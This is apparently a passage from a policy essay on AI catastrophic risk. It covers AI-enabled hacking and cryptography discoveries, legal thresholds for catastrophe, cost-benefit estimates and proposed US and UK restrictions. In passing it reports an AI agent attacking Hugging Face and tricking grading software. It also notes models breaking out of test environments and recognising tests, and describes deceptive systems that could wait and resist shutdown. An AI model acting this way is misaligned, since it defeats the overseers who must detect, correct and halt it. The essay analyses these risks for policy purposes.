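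The AI group did do better on four of the five separate tasks. A later statistical analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than double. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect on beginners in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. The models it used are now more than a year old. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might need help with only one step.

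### Attacks on computer networks

In a network attack, the attacker looks for a way in, finds a flaw in the software, writes a program that exploits it, and moves through the network to whatever is worth stealing or breaking. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI can make the first three steps faster and less expensive, and reduce the expertise they require. Damage can then spread between connected systems.

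A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers and requires no laboratory work, so a model that writes good code can both explain the steps and carry them out.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried, without human help.

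The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. But faster exploitation is dangerous by itself, because many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix after a flaw becomes public.

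The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it similarly limited the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

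A few days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had joined more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. Companies that sell both AI and security products have a commercial interest in such warnings. But according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, intelligence agencies had already warned in June that "The timeline is not years, it is months".

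### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some of the flaws that Mythos found were in encryption software, but they were programming mistakes, which programmers can fix with an update. A weakness in the mathematics is more serious because it affects all software that relies on it, however carefully that software was written.

Mythos found a weakness of this kind in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a website or software update comes from its supposed source. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes now in use. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Mythos discovered a symmetry in its underlying mathematics that nobody had exploited. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert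 in that branch of cryptography and mainly gave advice on managing the project.

Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026. It halves HAWK's effective key size, so keys would have to be twice as large to provide the same security. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and no working system used HAWK. Leiden University, which had helped to design the scheme, acknowledged the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the attack was published.

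The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that this attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Mythos's other main result was much harder to check. It made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers, 200 to 800 times faster, but it doesn't affect the full cipher. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. If models start producing many such results, governments may have to decide how to respond before anyone has finished checking them.

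The next discovery concerned cryptography in everyday use, unlike HAWK, which was only a candidate. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

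Three days earlier, the NSA had responded publicly by telling operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In its guidance, the NSA directs them to find and remove encryption methods the government has not approved, and suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for systems they cannot yet upgrade. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

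The two messages are compatible. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. A document that must stay secret for twenty years is therefore at risk now from a method that becomes practical in ten. Some equipment also keeps the same built-in protection for its whole working life. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency also wants operators to be able to swap algorithms quickly, in case AI finds more mathematical shortcuts.

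Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected algorithms in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though he stressed that it was not optional. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

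In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) quotes experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Part of the confusion over the government warnings came from a separate Anthropic announcement on 30 November about a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Sabin reported that, according to independent cryptographers, this attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical.

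Outsiders cannot judge how serious the secret weaknesses are. Two governments have confirmed them, which makes them hard to dismiss as publicity, but neither has described a practical attack. The official response is more useful for a comparison with existential risk. Agencies issued instructions under their existing powers, without needing a new law or agreement on where AI is heading.

### How much AI adds

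Sceptics object that attackers could already do most of this. Scientific papers are public, gangs shut down hospitals long before they had AI, and human cryptographers also break proposed codes. Anthropic itself mentions SIKE, an earlier candidate for a post-quantum standard, which an hour-long attack on a laptop broke completely. Restricting a model protects nobody if it only provides what a search engine would find.

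A good objection to some of the biological evidence is that a high score on a virology test does not show how much a model would help someone who already has a library and an internet connection. The trial by Hong and colleagues measured that difference and found no clear benefit to novices doing laboratory work. Anthropic's planning test found a large benefit, but it assessed only written plans.

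The objection is much weaker for cryptography. No search engine could have returned the attack on HAWK, because nobody had published it and two years of expert review had missed it. Whitehouse described the December discovery as new, too. In ordinary hacking, much of the change is in cost and speed. Gangs that could already attack one hospital may be able to attack many at once, which makes a larger catastrophe possible even if each break-in uses a familiar method.

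Still, the companies made these discoveries with models under their own control and could afford to spend $100,000 on a single problem. The findings are better evidence of what a well-funded state could do than of what a criminal could do with a public model. They give a government reasons to strengthen its defences as well as to restrict AI. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a limit on American models would not repair a weak code whose flaws a foreign laboratory could discover for itself.

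### How laws define a catastrophe

A law on catastrophic risk needs a threshold, so that a developer can tell which dangers it covers. California set one in SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online collection of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk through several conditions that must all hold:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material", and the developer's work on the model, or its use, would "materially contribute" to the harm.
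- The harm is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts criminally without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. Criminal acts here include cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

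Fifty-one serious injuries meet the threshold even if nobody dies, but exactly fifty deaths do not. Any such numbers would be arbitrary, but these also put the threshold far below the disasters that dominate public warnings, since a bad train crash can injure more than fifty people.

The law's definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This addresses the sceptics' objection, because a developer need not count a model's answer as dangerous if a textbook contains much the same information. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not cover lawful military operations, however many people they kill.

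Meeting the definition does not make a model illegal. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set a different threshold, "critical harm," which required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower test than California's.

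Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version aligned some key definitions with California's. The act now refers to "catastrophic risk" and lists nearly the same causes as California's law. One difference is that a model's evasion of control counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

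The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a minimum number of casualties. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could spread widely, and have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 for complying with the Act lists four risks that developers should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

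Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to shut down the computers of thirty hospitals. Twenty patients die, another forty-five are seriously injured, and the damage comes to $700 million. The 65 deaths and serious injuries meet California's casualty threshold, although the damage would not be enough on its own. But if a gang member directed every stage of the attack, it would fall outside the definition however many patients died, because the model acted under meaningful human supervision, did not evade anyone's control, and did not help with a listed weapon.

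If the gang instead gave the model a list of hospitals and left it to work alone, the attack would probably qualify, though lawyers could still argue about whether choosing the targets amounted to supervision. The final New York law has almost the same wording on this point, so the same argument would arise there. Under New York's earlier text, the attack would have been too small whether or not the gang supervised the model. The degree of supervision would matter much less in Europe, where a developer would have to consider the danger in either case if it came from the model's advanced capabilities and could spread at scale.

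California's definition therefore covers cyberattacks by AI acting alone but not those by people with AI assistance, which security agencies already worry about. For biological weapons, it covers even a model that only advises a human attacker. The difference may reflect a judgement that expert advice is what biological attackers find hardest to get.

All of these frameworks cover loss of control as well as misuse. A legislative finding in the AGORA text of SB 53 lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control together. Large developers must also assess the risk that a model used only internally might get around the company's oversight. Legislators have thus accepted part of the existential argument in a much more limited form. They had to agree only that a model out of control could injure more than 50 people, not that AI could permanently end human control.

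Even this smaller form has gaps. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so California would not count it as a loss of control that caused death or injury. It might count under a separate heading for models that deceive their developer to undermine its monitoring, if tricking the marking software qualifies and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The gradual handover would be even harder to fit into the law, because it might never involve a single incident for a developer to report.

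## From a risk to a restriction

A danger can be real without justifying a law. The law might fail to reduce the danger, or do more harm than it prevents. Anyone who wants to restrict AI because of extinction or mass casualties therefore needs four more premises:

1. The danger is probable enough to matter.
2. The restriction would make it less probable or less severe.
3. The cost is bearable.
4. Rivals who face no such limit would not cancel the gain.

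A ministry that proposes a lower speed limit can check the first two against decades of crash records. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so legislators have to rely on estimates and on reasoning about how each restriction would work.

### Whether the danger is probable enough

US agencies routinely weigh small chances of death against money, using the "value of a statistical life". If 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a measure likely to save one of them, they value a statistical life at $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that agencies commonly use about that figure or more. The Transportation Department's value for 2024 was $13.7 million.

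The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million each, their lives come to $3,400 trillion, and multiplying that sum by a yearly probability of extinction gives the expected loss per year:

| Yearly probability | Expected US deaths | Expected loss | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3,400 | $34 billion | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion | 12% |
| 1% | 3.4 million | $34 trillion | 118% |

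Using the Transportation Department's value would raise every loss by 37 per cent, which is small compared with the thousandfold gap between the top and bottom rows. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent by 2070, spread evenly over the 49 years, is about 0.1 per cent a year. It belongs in the middle row if permanent disempowerment is as bad as death. Even in the top row, expected deaths equal almost a tenth of those on American roads, which is a serious safety problem.

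The method fails in the bottom row, since no country can spend more than it produces. People reveal the value of a statistical life when they accept or avoid small personal risks, and that value may not apply when everyone might die together. The table gives the size of the whole danger, and the value of a law depends on how much of that danger it removes. A law that removed a tenth would be worth $3.4 billion a year in the first case and $3.4 trillion in the last.

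Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who argue that people can limit AI's power, object to putting any number in the first column. Their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* considers three ways to justify a probability: counting past cases, as insurers do with accidents; calculating from theory and observation, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes using physics and a survey of the sky; and relying on forecasters' personal judgement. AI extinction has no past cases and no comparable theory, so only personal judgement is left.

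Nobody can check that judgement for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters, and the true chance of each is 0.01 per cent. Almost certainly none of them happens. But there would also be a 60 per cent chance of none happening if the forecaster were right, so the outcome is only weak evidence of a hundredfold error. Discussion does not seem to help much either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

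Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base costly restrictions on such figures, and should prefer measures that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

The usual reply appeals to precaution. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, where damage may be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible damage, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Uncertainty about a probability also doesn't make it small. Someone who thinks the three probabilities in the table are equally likely to be right should act on their average, 0.37 per cent a year, nearly all of which comes from the highest.

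That last step is also the reply's weakness, because it gives the most influence to whoever supplies the most alarming number. Precaution can also support the opposite policy if slowing AI would delay medicines or leave a country defenceless. The words "cost-effective" in the Rio text avoid some of this trouble, but applying them requires the calculation that precaution was supposed to replace.

A break-even calculation gets further. It starts with the law and asks how probable extinction would have to be for the law to pay for itself:

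break-even probability = yearly cost / (share of the danger removed × $3,400 trillion)

A law that costs $10 billion a year and removes a tenth of the danger pays for itself if the yearly probability is above 0.003 per cent. For a pause that costs 1 per cent of GDP, or about $290 billion, the probability must be above 0.017 per cent if the pause removes half the danger, and above 0.85 per cent if it removes only a hundredth. A legislator can therefore support the law without deciding between the superforecasters and the experts, since both have reason to accept cheap measures that work. Their dispute over probability matters for expensive measures, particularly if nobody knows how well they work.

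Jones asks a related question: how much of its income should a society spend on reducing the risk? Jones imagines a typical person who divides this decade's income between consumption and safety, then faces a single risk of extinction at the end of it. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1 per cent rise in spending. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 for a typical American. If effectiveness is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent, so the person should spend a little under 2 per cent of income.

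The full model gives much higher figures. In its baseline, the risk over ten years is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending averages above 8 per cent. The model counts only people alive today, so the result does not depend on a duty to future generations. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was roughly 0.3 per cent.

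Jones's baseline is very close to the middle row of the table, because 0.1 per cent a year is about 1 per cent a decade. Putting the other two rows into the same equation shows that the best level of spending depends heavily on the probability. At 1 per cent a year, it is nearly 40 per cent of GDP. At 0.001 per cent a year, it is zero, because the first dollar would buy only about four cents' worth of safety. With the other baseline settings unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24 per cent over the decade.

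The effectiveness figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. Jones also models spending, such as paying for research, whereas a restriction might cost the government almost nothing and still be expensive for everyone else. But the model undermines one common reason for inaction, that only people who care about the far future should worry about small risks of extinction.

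### What each restriction would do

Legislators can choose among several kinds of restriction, and each one relies on a different account of how the danger would arise. These were the main proposals in early December 2026:

| Kind of restriction | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or pause | Sanders and Casar's bill (US) | Announced |
| Ban or pause | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Not law |
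| Approval before release | Schiff's MONITOR Act (US) | Introduced 3 December |
| Government evaluation and limits on capability growth | SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft |
| Regulator without binding federal safety standards | Trahan's FRONTIER Act (US) | Revised; July version in committee |
| Required off-switch | Lieu and Moran's bill (US) | Introduced in July |
| Last-resort shutdown powers | Amendment NC12 (UK) | Not law |

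A ban on superintelligence fits the existential argument most closely. It rests on the assumption that nobody will find a reliable way to control such a system in time, so the only safe course is not to build one. Such a ban is difficult to enforce because it has to take effect before superintelligence exists. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so inspectors would have to act on earlier signs, such as the amount of computing power used or how much of the research AI is already doing. A pause also needs a rule for ending it. Without one, supporters may disagree about whether they are backing a few months' delay or a permanent ban.

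Neither measure does much about misuse of existing models. The systems that found weaknesses in cryptography are not superintelligent, and stopping the next training run would not withdraw them.

Requiring approval before release is less drastic. In September, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, gave both kinds of reason for legislating, citing "the existential threat to humankind" and developers' loss of control over colluding agents. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the resulting MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the checking.

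Requiring a licence to release a model presupposes that the danger begins when the public gets it. This is largely true of misuse, because a terrorist cannot use a model that never leaves the company. Loss of control, however, may begin before release. OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack, so a check at release would have come too late or not at all.

The SAFE AI Act addresses that gap. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. As Hashim and colleagues explain, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their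 models took against third parties, which would presumably include breaking into another company's computers.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI centre, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and set minimum levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. This part of the draft depends most on the existential argument. The speed of progress matters if AI might improve itself faster than people can check the results. Someone worried only about hackers has little reason to care how fast a company's models improve, as long as the company tests each one.

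In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued in more familiar terms that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Maloy wanted developers to show that they had "done their homework". Neither statement mentions extinction. A member can vote for these powers as ordinary product regulation, though some of the powers would be hard to explain without that larger fear.

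Timing is the draft's main weakness. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably have overtaken the best human researchers by then, while Erdil expects that to happen years later.

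The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the three American regulatory bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version in July with four cosponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, in part, to the Science Committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce with deliberately narrow powers to write rules. That official would license private "independent verification organisations" to audit developers and have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July bill also let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even if the company used it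 only internally.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It rests on the assumptions that outside scrutiny and the threat of an emergency order will make companies careful, and that nobody in government yet knows enough to write a good standard. Those assumptions are reasonable for a young technology, but without such standards an auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan but not that the plan was good enough.

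Of the possible restrictions on AI, a required off-switch depends least on agreement about the future. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill in July that would require one. The bill would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

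An off-switch works only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI did not realise during the attack that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so a switch alone would not have helped. The switch also has to reach every copy of a model, and a developer can stop only the copies on its own computers, not those that users have downloaded or that the model has made elsewhere. An off-switch therefore protects well against faults that people notice early, but poorly against the system in the existential argument, which is deceptive and waits before acting.

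Last-resort powers, such as those in the British amendment NC12, let public authorities decide to shut AI systems down. They rest on the assumption that an emergency could develop too fast for a legislature to respond. The United States lacks such a power, and according to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. With a clear emergency power, officials, companies and courts would at least know the conditions for a shutdown in advance. But the power could be used only once an emergency had begun, and by then a system capable of resisting shutdown might have had months to prepare.

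None of the three American regulatory bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators still wanted to combine a power to block models with an override of state law. The bills will lapse in less than a month, when this Congress ends. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan get a hearing, though any bill would still need the president's signature.

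The executive branch has built some of this without a statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for frontier models, reportedly completed in August and never published, is voluntary in name only. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to put current practice into law, and report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An unpublished system lets the government act quickly, but companies cannot easily challenge it and a later president can drop it.

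### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated its own proposal privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the findings.

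To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026) collects several safety advocates' objections in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators who need no licence will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

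The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI without giving the Commerce Department power to set its own standards. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a federal law that displaces state protections should at least be adaptable.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had been promoting since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the override of state law "not precise enough" and promised a revision. Hashim also credits the draft with good rules on company security and with ways to handle automated AI research and containment failures. The demand for a court order is easier to understand given Anthropic's months of conflict with the Pentagon, because an official who can halt a product without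 answering to a judge can use that power to punish a critic.

The word "imminent" creates a deeper problem for anyone moved by the existential argument. A 1 per cent chance of extinction has enormous expected harm, but it is not imminent in any ordinary sense, and no official could prove to a judge that it was. The draft's test would allow action against a model caught helping someone make a pathogen, but almost never against one that might seek power later, which is the kind of case where waiting for proof is most dangerous. Some sceptics will regard this limit as a strength, because it stops officials from closing a business on a guess.

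### Choosing what to regulate

Each of these laws has to identify the models or companies it covers. Many use a threshold of 10^26 for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law uses this threshold, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act combined it with tests of company revenue and spending, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can calculate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Larger models used to be generally more capable, so the count was a fair proxy for how dangerous a model was.

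Training compute has become a much worse measure of how dangerous a model is. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. Better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. If a new technique halves the operations needed, a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 takes 0.6 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers it, although it is just as dangerous. A company might remain covered because of one larger model, but duties that apply to each frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold.

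A lower threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also weaker ones that pose no special danger, and it would need lowering again after the next improvement. Another option is to set the threshold by company size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. Such a rule spares start-ups and universities, and it doesn't go out of date when training methods improve. But revenue doesn't measure danger, and a small, well-funded laboratory might build an exceptionally capable model before it sells anything.

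OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model captures patterns in text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Companies would agree on a limit and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss tracks a model's quality more closely than compute does because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool with drawbacks as a basis for limits. One drawback is that it does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

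For dangers that arise inside companies, the best measure may describe the company's work rather than a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By the company's own estimate, based on ratings from its models, Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Those figures are directly relevant to automated AI research, but outsiders can't check them without access to the company, and people could disagree about what it means to have "led" a piece of work.

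Testing what models can do would be the most direct approach, and the bills that require evaluations rely on it. Its weakness, as already noted, is that models increasingly recognise tests. A sensible law would probably use a crude measure to decide who must be evaluated, use the evaluations to decide what happens next, and let a regulator update both. That favours the SAFE AI draft over a statute that sets a numerical threshold and leaves Congress to revise it.

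### Whether the cost is bearable

The direct costs fall on a small number of rich companies. The most common complaint is about confidentiality. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, as saying that the bill's audits could endanger "entrepreneurs’ trade secrets and private records". The bill's penalty was $1 million per violation, which is little for a leading AI company. An audit that found a serious fault might therefore be far more expensive than the fine for hiding it.

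Governments also need money and skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. With too few staff, the agency must either delay models or approve them without adequate review. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories and thinks that government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. If so, the SAFE AI draft has the better design on this point, because MONITOR and FRONTIER would require years of work to create an auditing profession for only a few firms.

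Delay could do much more harm, in lives as well as money. About three million Americans die each year. Suppose AI-assisted medicine would reduce that number by 1 per cent, and a restriction postponed it by a year. About 30,000 more people would die. If the same restriction also removed a tenth of a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction for that year, it would save an expected 34,000 American lives, so the two effects would nearly balance. The expected saving would be only 340 lives if the risk were 0.001 per cent, but 340,000 if it were 1 per cent, so the restriction would be clearly worthwhile only at the higher risk. Jones's earlier work reached the compatible conclusion that people may reasonably accept fairly large risks to get AI if it lowers mortality.

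This is a strong argument against a broad pause for anyone who accepts the lower probabilities, but it hardly affects the other proposals. An off-switch delays nothing, and a month of testing before release would do about a twelfth of the harm of the year's delay in the example. A law could also hold back the most dangerous work while letting medical researchers keep using existing models. The example leaves out everyone abroad and everyone not yet born. Including them would raise the stakes on both sides, though only extinction would take away all future lives.

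### Whether rivals would cancel the gain

The most common objection in Washington is that if the United States restricts its AI companies, Chinese companies will build the same systems a little later. The world would then face the same danger, and the United States would have lost its lead.

Suppose that two countries are developing advanced AI, and each programme has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 9.75 per cent. If one country stops, the chance falls to 5 per cent, so restraint by one side removes nearly half the danger even if the other continues. The gain disappears only if the remaining programme becomes about twice as dangerous, perhaps because it attracts the other's researchers or because its developers cut corners when they see a chance to win.

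The objection is stronger if the first superintelligence determines everything that follows. Stopping one programme would then change only who wins, so the important question would be which developer is more careful. American supporters of the race usually assume that their own side would be, but after the summer of 2026 they need to argue for that assumption.

Whether rival governments would hold back also depends on what each thinks it is racing towards. If superintelligence is a weapon that its owner controls, each side does best by building it whatever the other does, so both would have a motive to cheat on an agreement. If it is likely to escape anyone's control, building it first is no advantage. Each side would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and the obstacle would be mistrust. So someone who fully accepts the existential argument has less reason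 to believe in the race than someone who doubts it. A politician who warns of extinction but insists on building superintelligence first must also claim that their own country can control what others cannot.

Rivalry also counts against some restrictions much more than others. A pause directly gives rivals more time. Requiring an off-switch slows development only a little, and rules that stop foreign spies from copying a model could protect an American lead. Emergency powers don't slow development until someone uses them. Rivalry is therefore a serious objection to a unilateral ban but a weak one to most of the FRONTIER Act.

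The other reply to the race argument is to make the limit mutual. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it urged Washington to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A hearing on 23 September 2026 covered the idea of an agreement between the United States and China, which Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has pursued in letters.

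Past treaties suggest that verification would be the hard part. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and both destroyed the banned missiles. AI falls between the two. Large data centres are hard to hide, but from the outside a computer training a forbidden model looks much like one doing permitted work. Counting chips may not reveal who is at the frontier either, given the models trained below 10^26 operations.

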